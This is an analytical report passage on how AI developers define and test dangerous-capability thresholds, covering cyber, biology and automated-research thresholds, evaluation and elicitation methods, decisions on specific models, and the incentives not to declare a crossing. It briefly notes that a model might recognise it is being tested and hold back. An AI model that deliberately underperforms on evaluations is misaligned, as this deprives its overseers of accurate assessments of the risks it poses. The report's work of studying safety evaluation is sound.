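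Google defines its misuse CCLs in terms of harm, which brings them closer to measuring R, the safeguards a model needs, than a threshold based on capability alone. Evaluators can't observe expected harm in a test, so they have to estimate it from the number of attackers, the model's effect on their chances of success, and the damage a successful attack would do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The model adds 20 × 0.009 × 10,000 = 1,800 expected deaths a year. If only 2 groups try, it adds 180. Laboratory tests of the model would give the same results in both cases, because they provide evidence only about the change in the chance of success.

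Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the expected harm itself must be severe, or that the model must make a severe event more likely. With only 2 groups, the model would meet the second condition but might not meet the first.

### A cyber threshold, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has two alternative conditions. The first is that a model with tools can find and develop working zero-day exploits without human help. Testers could check some of its phrases almost mechanically:

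| OpenAI's phrase | What a tester could specify | What still needs judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "tool-augmented" | A list of tools and a computing budget | Whether real attackers would have better ones |
| "functional" | The exploit works on a test machine | Very little |
| "zero-day" | Nobody has reported the flaw before | Very little |
| "of all severity levels" | Scores on a standard severity scale | Whether the model has to find minor flaws as well as serious ones |
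| "many" | A minimum number of systems | What that number should be |
| "hardened" | A list of defences that must be active | How much defence is enough |
| "real-world critical systems" | Copies of software in actual use | Which systems are critical, and whether the copies are realistic |
| "without human intervention" | A log of everything people did during the test | Whether choosing the target or setting up the tools counts |

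A large number of exploits therefore doesn't settle whether a model meets the threshold. CNA reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That is strong evidence for the "functional" and "zero-day" criteria. But all of those flaws are in the same piece of software, and "helped develop" doesn't specify how much of the work people did.

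The second condition is that the model can devise and execute "novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A tester can tell from the prompt whether the goal was high-level, and can check whether the attack succeeded. Judging whether the strategy was novel requires an expert, and experts may disagree because a new attack can consist entirely of old techniques.

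OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced in September 2026 that a model had reached the threshold, loosely paraphrases it as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This leaves out the severity levels and the requirement that the systems be critical. It also seems easier to satisfy than "without human intervention", because a person could guide some of the steps. OpenAI may have simplified the wording for a general audience, but an evaluator who took it literally could conclude that a model had reached the threshold when it would not qualify under the original wording.

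### A biology threshold, phrase by phrase

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The current version is unusually detailed, with four footnotes that explain its vaguer phrases. A "well-resourced team" could have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. The "small number" of world-leading specialists is in the hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world with nothing better than the AI models of 2023.

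Evaluators could, in principle, apply these definitions by hiring three similar teams and giving one the new model, another a world-leading specialist, and the third a model from 2023. If the team with the new model did about as well as the team with the specialist, and much better than the team with the 2023 model, the new model would seem to "functionally substitute" for the specialist.

Nobody could run the whole experiment, though, because Anthropic's threshold covers everything from designing the agent to spreading it. Evaluators could use harmless substitutes for some stages, but they would have to guess whether a team that succeeded at each stage separately could also combine them. Three teams are also too few to distinguish the model's effect from luck, and thirty would cost at least tens of millions of dollars.

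This kind of experiment can't test other parts of the threshold. Anthropic assumes that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons. If hands-on laboratory skill were the main obstacle, the team would still fail even if a model could replace the specialist. The weapon must also have the potential to do at least as much damage as COVID-19, which evaluators could estimate only with epidemiological models.

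The footnotes narrow the range of reasonable disagreement but don't set a cutoff score. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### How far apart the thresholds are

The frameworks have few thresholds in any one domain:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | 2 | 2 | 2 (1 TCL, 1 CCL) |
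| Cyberattacks | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI research | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Misalignment | 1 | 0 | 1 (TCL) |
| Manipulation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A framework with two thresholds has three tiers, including the one below the lower threshold. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, but *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, points out that Low and Medium arguably had no effect, since every model is at least Low.

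OpenAI intends its High and Critical thresholds to differ in kind. It says a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at Critical could open unprecedented ones. This comes close to claiming that the thresholds lie at real breakpoints. The High threshold for AI self-improvement is an exception. OpenAI treats it mainly as a milestone by which it must have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical models will require, so that it has enough time to build those safeguards.

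Well-spaced thresholds can still be too high. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2023 version, argued that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still reported being "moderately worried" about the thresholds in version 2, especially for cyber. Setting the cyber threshold too high could also delay safeguards against misalignment, because cyber is the only category in which reaching High triggers them.

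Google's two CBRN thresholds cover a narrower range of attackers than Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. Both of Google's thresholds concern people with low to medium resources, and Google has no higher threshold for expert teams designing new weapons. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds range from amateurs with known weapons to skilled people with new ones.

A model can cross one developer's threshold and miss another's, even when the two seem to describe the same danger. Anthropic's non-novel weapons threshold and OpenAI's High threshold both concern people with basic technical training. OpenAI requires only that they can create the weapon, while Anthropic requires that they can also use it. A model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen but not spreading it would meet OpenAI's threshold and could miss Anthropic's. But Anthropic requires only significant help, while OpenAI requires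 help that "enables" the novice to succeed.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's higher biology thresholds differ more than their lower ones. OpenAI's describes an expert who may already have the necessary knowledge and uses the model to go further, while Anthropic's describes a team that lacks a specialist and uses the model in place of one. A model that made the world's best virologists more dangerous but could not replace any of them could therefore reach OpenAI's Critical threshold without reaching Anthropic's novel weapons threshold. OpenAI's threshold also covers a model that can make a known, regulated pathogen without human involvement, and Anthropic has no equivalent.

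The thresholds for AI research differ partly in their numbers. Anthropic's includes a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, so that a new generation of models takes about 4 weeks instead of about 20. Google gives no number, only the phrase "substantially accelerating". In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold effective scale-up. At twice the speed, a year would bring an 81-fold scale-up, and at five times the speed, 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts model generations instead of effective scale-up. A model that doubled the speed of AI progress could cross Anthropic's only AI research threshold while remaining at High in OpenAI's framework, unless OpenAI also considered it a superhuman researcher.

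## How a developer decides that a threshold has been reached

Evaluators usually can't observe a dangerous ability directly, so they look for evidence that a model is above or below the threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model in May 2025, divides the company's tests into two groups. Rule-out tests check whether a model fails at something the dangerous ability would require. If it fails, the model is below the threshold. Rule-in tests check whether the model has crossed the threshold. They require consistent success on harder tasks and usually involve trials with people.

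A model can also do too well on the easy tests for anyone to rule out that it has crossed the threshold, while nobody has good enough evidence to show that it has. How a framework handles such cases matters a lot, because several of the most important decisions so far have been about them.

Most of Anthropic's tests were designed to rule out a capability, and evidence that could confirm one was scarce across the industry. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Without such a trial, a developer may suspect that its model has crossed a biology threshold but will struggle to show it.

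### From test scores to a decision

Evaluators start by choosing proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and tests whether a model can supply critical information at each one. Anthropic focuses on the steps where attackers are most likely to get stuck. Developers don't always test every danger themselves. For Opus 4, Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks, and gave Anthropic only high-level results because the details are sensitive.

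The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Both companies test versions of a model that rarely or never refuse, and give them tools such as web search. Anthropic's testers also study the model's failures and rewrite their prompts to fix them.

The number of attempts alone can change the result. A model that solves a task in 15 percent of its attempts has a 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. The higher figure may be more realistic, since an attacker can try again, though the attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts and having the model reason step by step. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models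 was low.

OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hold back.

Evaluators then compare the scores with a cutoff. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. A score above an indicative threshold suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI can then order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, red-teaming by experts or an assessment by an outside organisation.

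Anthropic specified some of its tests in the policy itself until October 2024. According to its changelog, it stopped because fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff then had to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the argument to include forecasts of how much the model's results might improve before the next full round of testing. Relying on an argument instead of fixed tests lets evaluators use the best evidence available, but it also gives the people making the argument more say over what counts as passing.

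At Anthropic, the chief executive made the final decision together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They had to share this decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, before going ahead with a release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

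Anthropic and OpenAI handle inconclusive evidence differently. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected that this might lead it to adopt stronger safeguards long before a model was demonstrably close to the threshold. OpenAI's framework has no such default. If the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. If the group is unsure, it can ask for a deep dive, but the framework doesn't specify what to conclude if the deep dive is also inconclusive.

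### How often to test and how early to act

A model in training can cross a threshold between two rounds of tests. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, tried to prevent this with frequent testing and a safety buffer, both measured in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvements in training methods. Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to trigger while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the real threshold.

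In the worst case, a model narrowly avoids triggering the tests. If its effective compute at that point is 1, the real threshold is at 6. The model triggers the next scheduled test at 4, which leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 in effective compute before it becomes dangerous.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold rise takes about seven months (log₁₀4 ≈ 0.6 years) and a sixfold rise about nine months. Anthropic would therefore have about two months between the late trigger and the threshold, although at that pace the three-month tests would usually give it more warning.

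| Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a fourfold rise | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10× | 7.2 months | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 36× | 4.6 months | 2.4× | 6× |
| 81× | 3.8 months | 3× | 9× |

The last row shows the pace in Anthropic's example of AI progress at twice its normal speed. If a company tested only every six months, 36-fold annual growth would use up the sixfold buffer between tests, and 81-fold growth would exceed it.

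The calculation is easy, but it only works if evaluators know where the real threshold is. To set a sixfold buffer, they have to predict from today's test results what a model with six times the effective compute could do. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It said its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on past observations and rough predictions.

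Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That is reasonable as long as the trend continues, but a buffer is most valuable when a capability arrives suddenly, and rough predictions are likely to fail in that same situation. Anthropic acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

The same review found that the latest evaluations had finished three days late because the teams wanted more time for elicitation. Anthropic decided that the three-month schedule was making the teams rush, and extended it to six months. It kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the sixfold buffer with the informal forecasts. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a model could gain a factor of about 3.2 in six months, so the time limit would require a full assessment before the fourfold trigger did. Anthropic also wanted about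 a month to finish each assessment and make a decision, during which effective compute would grow by about another 20 percent.

Anthropic's current policy has no compute interval. The company publishes a Risk Report covering its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow determination delays the analysis.

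### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic published an unusual amount of evidence for its decision on Opus 4. It tested for CBRN-3, the lower of its two weapons thresholds, by comparing what people could do with the model's help to what they could do with the tools of 2023.

In one trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had either Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet group 42 percent and the Opus group 63 percent.

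In a second kind of test, the models had to complete two long virology tasks on their own, designing the workflow and the laboratory protocols. In a third, which had no fixed pass mark, Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and wrote a report.

| Test | Mark for ruling CBRN-3 out | Mark for ruling it in | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning trial, score relative to control group | 2.8× or less | 5× or more | 1.70× | 2.53× |
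| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% | Above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Below 50% | Above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questioning by experts | None | None | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Substantially more risk in parts of the process |

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold but couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached it. It therefore released Opus 4 under the stronger ASL-3 safeguards.

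The scores alone did not determine those conclusions. Opus 4's result in the planning trial was below 2.8, the level at which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to that level. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's rule required additional evaluation, and Anthropic concluded from the other evidence that the model had not reached the threshold. Deloitte's specialists had found Sonnet 4 about as capable as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

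Caution about Opus 4 seems right, because the planning trial was small and noisy. Anthropic reported the control group's average as 25 percent, plus or minus 13 percentage points. Opus 4's uplift would have been about 1.7 if that average had been 38 percent and about 5.3 if it had been 12 percent, a range that includes both marks.

The trial was also poorly suited to showing that a model had crossed the threshold, although it could show that one had not. With the control group at 25 percent, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, short of the fivefold mark. Anthropic's alternative mark was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two average scores, no result could have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

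Some evidence suggested that Opus 4 had not reached the threshold. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, and Opus 4 made errors during the expert questioning that would have stopped many real attackers. Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out, and Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill mattered or how uplift in its tests translated to the real world. But the tests may have understated what the models could do. On the first virology task, the finished models did better than the versions without safeguards that Anthropic had tested.

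In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company wasn't certain that the model posed a severe bioweapon risk but hadn't ruled out that it could help a novice terrorist. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how Anthropic had reached this conclusion from its tests. The published numbers partly explain it, but Anthropic withheld some results and pass marks as too sensitive, and shared them only with its outside testing partners.

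Waiting for better tests doesn't necessarily resolve the uncertainty. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

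### OpenAI's precautionary decisions

OpenAI made similar decisions about two products without definitive evidence that either model had crossed the relevant threshold. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High in biology. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's framework allows safeguards for a model that hasn't demonstrably crossed a threshold, but doesn't clearly require them. OpenAI bases its determinations on "holistic judgment", so its Safety Advisory Group can recommend safeguards for one such model and none for another with similar evidence. Anthropic had less freedom in 2025, because its policy determined what happened next once the company admitted that it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

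### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and automated AI research

To rule out AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's job, Anthropic originally considered it sufficient to show that a model couldn't do the company's two-to-eight-hour software tasks. Once a model can do those tasks, this quick test can't rule out the threshold, and evaluators have to judge whether the model could do the whole job.

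Anthropic based that judgement partly on a survey of its own technical staff about whether the models could replace a junior researcher. The staff were well placed to answer, since they know the job and use the models every day. They may notice problems that no benchmark covers, such as a model that writes good code but spends a week on a pointless experiment.

When a developer surveys its own researchers about whether a model has reached a threshold, the company's obligations depend on their answers, and many of them may own shares in it. Each person also sees only some of the model's work. The developer also has to set a pass mark for the survey. If 3 researchers in 20 thought the model could do the job, they might be mistaken, or they might be the 3 who had learned to use it best. In the second case, averaging their answers with everyone else's would hide the most useful evidence, because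 a capability threshold is about what the model can do in skilled hands.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder, as it had already noted for Opus 4.5, and it did not want to rely on its subjective assessments alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the Opus 4.6 report with the determination.

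The policy required a written case on misalignment for a model that had crossed the threshold. The sabotage report covered some of the same material, so Anthropic did part of that work without declaring that the model had crossed it.

This looks less cautious than the decision on Opus 4, even though the policy had the same default for both. Anthropic evidently thought it had shown that Opus 4.6 was far enough below the threshold, but an outsider can't easily check a conclusion that depends so much on staff opinion. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later and dropped AI R&D-4.

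### The incentive not to declare

Under a step function, a small difference in a test result near the threshold can greatly change what a developer must do. On a test with a pass mark of 80 percent, a rise from 60 to 78 percent might require nothing new, while a rise from 79 to 81 could require new safeguards and a delayed release. If requirements rose gradually with capability, the rise from 79 to 81 would add little to them, and the developer would have much less reason to care which side of the mark the model fell on.

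The consequences of deciding that a model has reached a threshold can be large. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they could include a pause in development and deployment. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a model had already passed the next level during training, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. Under OpenAI's policy, if a model reaches Critical, the company should halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

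The developer also doesn't bear all the costs of missing a crossing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that declaring that a model has crossed the threshold costs a company $100 million. If the model has crossed, releasing it without stronger safeguards would cause $10 billion in expected damage. For society, the declaration is worth its cost once the chance of a crossing exceeds 1 percent. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it would prefer to wait until the chance exceeds 10 percent.

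Evaluators can keep a model below a threshold for quite a while without falsifying any results. They make many defensible choices, such as how many attempts to allow, how long to spend improving the prompts, and which experts to believe, and they could settle each close call in the convenient direction. Anthropic's first policy created an opportunity for this even after a test had triggered. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse whether the test had been too conservative. If it had been, Anthropic could write new tests and continue. That is a sensible way to handle false alarms, but the company would be judging its own tests when it had most to gain from rejecting them.

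The public record so far contains more evidence of developers acting as a precaution than avoiding a declaration that a threshold has been reached. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 even though the model scored below the company's own rule-out mark, and OpenAI twice treated a model as High without definitive evidence. In all three cases, the developer had plausible grounds for not doing so. OpenAI also declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, when its framework attached the heaviest consequences to that finding.

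But these examples are only partly reassuring, because precaution is easier when the safeguards are ready. Anthropic says that it could implement ASL-3 without undue burden on its operations, and warns that this may not be true of higher levels. A precautionary decision is also easier to reverse than a firm one. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold. And a developer may benefit from declaring that its model has reached a threshold, because this advertises how capable the model is.

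Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Declaring a crossing would probably not have been very expensive, since Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and was already writing much of the misalignment analysis, so a purely financial explanation is weak. But under the policy, declaring a crossing would also have required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough below the next AI research threshold, for which it had not yet written the security standard.

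Anthropic's current policy makes it easier for the company to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, mostly because the admission now commits it to less. Anthropic no longer unconditionally promises to meet the safeguards recommended at each threshold. Crossing the threshold for automated AI research still has consequences. The model then counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and is significantly redacted. In some circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it must also delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

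The public record is also biased, because declared crossings are visible, while a crossing that a developer missed or chose not to declare may leave no trace. Outside evaluators could look for such cases by retesting old models with newer elicitation methods and comparing the results with the original determinations. If models were regularly found to have crossed thresholds that their developers had ruled out, that would mean the original tests were too weak or the judgements too generous. The retests alone wouldn't distinguish honest mistakes from convenient ones, but honest mistakes should be about as common when safeguards are cheap as when they are expensive.

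## Whether capability and danger rise sharply at the thresholds

Before any developer had published a framework, researchers were arguing about whether AI abilities arrive suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models did no better than chance and larger models did well. The paper called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. A threshold can mark a real jump if dangerous abilities behave this way, but if they grow gradually, it is closer to a convenient point at which to require stronger safeguards.

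Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps in measured capability to how researchers had scored the tests. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If the answer has four digits and a model gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). At 80 percent per digit its score is 41 percent, and at 95 percent per digit it is 81 percent. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a steep rise in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

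*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their average error in predicting text instead of by their size. On some tests, models stayed at chance until this error fell below a certain level and then began to improve, even under a more gradual scoring method.

Partial credit can also be the wrong way to judge a model. In a LessWrong discussion of the Schaeffer paper, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, one commenter quotes an older complaint that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its score on a standard text-prediction test. For dangerous tasks, all-or-nothing scoring is often the realistic choice. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a network hasn't taken it over, although he may have stolen something useful.

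### How smooth progress can produce a jump in harm

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model has to complete all of them. If it succeeds at each step independently with probability p, its chance of completing the attack is p³². The table compares this with shorter and longer attacks.

| Success rate per step | 10-step attack | 32-step attack | 100-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 3% | Less than 0.01% |
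| 97% | 74% | 38% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90 to 97 percent makes a 32-step attack 11 times as likely to succeed. A 100-step attack would still succeed only 5 percent of the time, so the level of capability at which danger rises sharply depends on the length of the attack.

Attackers can also try more than once. With 100 independent attempts at the 32-step attack, the chance of at least one success is about 8 percent when p is 80 percent and 97 percent when p is 90 percent. Repeated attempts shift the steep part of the curve to a much lower level of capability, so a developer that bases a threshold on single attempts could set it too high. This matters more for cyberattacks, which are often easy to repeat, than for biological weapons, where a failed attempt may use up weeks of work and scarce materials.

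The steps in a real attack aren't independent. A model can notice and fix its mistakes, which makes long attacks easier than the formula implies. But several steps may need the same skill, and a model without that skill will fail however often it tries. When a later model acquires the skill, the success rate could jump for that reason alone, rather than because small probabilities are multiplied together.

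### The UK's simulated network attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack called "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to a small company's network and has to progress from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

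The first version of Mythos Preview completed 38 percent more steps than Opus 4.6. It also completed at least one attack, while Opus 4.6 completed none.

The simple formula describes this only roughly. If every run had ended at the first failed step, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3 percent per step, and an average of 22 steps about 97.6 percent. At those rates, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 2 attempts in 10 and Mythos Preview between 4 and 5, but both finished fewer. With only ten attempts, this could be bad luck, or some of the later steps could be much harder than the rest. The formula also assumes that a run ends at the first failure, but AISI let the models continue until they had used 100 million tokens, and they were still making progress as they approached that limit.

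The pace of improvement may have changed too. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI estimates how long a task can be, in hours of an expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI doesn't know whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its tests can't easily show which, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models complete nearly all of those even under a strict limit of 2.5 million tokens.

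### On either side of OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is the best place to look for a sharp rise in capability or danger, because evaluators have tested models on both sides of it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and later rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

AISI tested both models on Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger defences than the company in The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI asked the models to recover the password hash of an administrator in the research network and gave them no hints. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2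 Astra.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it.

On shorter tests, the same two models look much closer together. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a security company, includes challenges that test individual skills:

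| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The same improvement can produce a small gap on short tests and a total gap on a long one. Someone who had seen only the short-test scores would probably have expected a moderate improvement on Zero Energy. If an attack required ten tasks of the second kind in a row, an 85 percent success rate on each would give Sol a 20 percent chance of completing it, while Astra would hardly ever fail. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the steps of a real attack are as hard as Irregular's challenges.

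AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier simulations. This suggests that the models attack differently from earlier ones, as well as making fewer mistakes. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report on the test, this behaviour supports OpenAI's Critical rating.

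The conditions favoured the models, though. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences from a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, some of the usual Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. The network also had automated defences but no security staff.

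The lack of staff watching the network may matter most, because Astra was no better than Sol at evasion in Irregular's tests. The gap between them could be much smaller on a monitored network. Irregular also found that Astra couldn't successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's threshold requires success against "hardened" targets, so unless a target can be hardened without being fully hardened, Zero Energy and Irregular's tests support different answers about whether Astra meets it.

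The results also bear on whether danger stays flat within a tier, because OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same one. Both models succeeded in every run, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours instead of 42.6 and cost $168 instead of $429. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore afford about two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra.

A jump in test scores doesn't necessarily produce a jump in actual harm. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and that its release caused no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about what GPT-5.5 could do without safeguards, which is what capability thresholds concern.

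### Steady progress on a broad index

AISI sees the growth in cyber ability largely as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If general ability had jumped when developers declared their models had reached thresholds, a broad measure of progress should show the jump.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch gives OpenAI's o1 about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. In September 2026, Epoch estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

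The index shows no obvious break at the precautionary decisions on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), ChatGPT agent (July 2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), or at Astra's declaration. The best score rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra. At 14 points a year, it would have risen by about 15, so the difference amounts to less than two months of ordinary progress.

Epoch does find one break, estimating in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The break came more than a year before Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, so it can't correspond to any of the thresholds.

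The index is weak evidence against jumps in particular dangers, because an average over many skills can hide a sudden change in one of them. Astra's success on Zero Energy, for example, would barely move it. Epoch's modelling choices also determine how much ability a point represents, and a point near 160 could add much more danger than a point near 130. But the index's steady trend is evidence against the idea that all of a model's abilities jump together when it enters a new tier.

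### Pachocki's perplexity figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different measure of general progress. In November 2026 he published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, which is their average error in predicting the next token of a text. At each point, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over the whole text. A lower value means better predictions.

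The middle column below converts his figures into the typical probability a model gives to the correct token, assuming he used natural logarithms. For example, a log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to e⁻⁰·⁹⁹ = 37 percent.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
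| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he can't predict |

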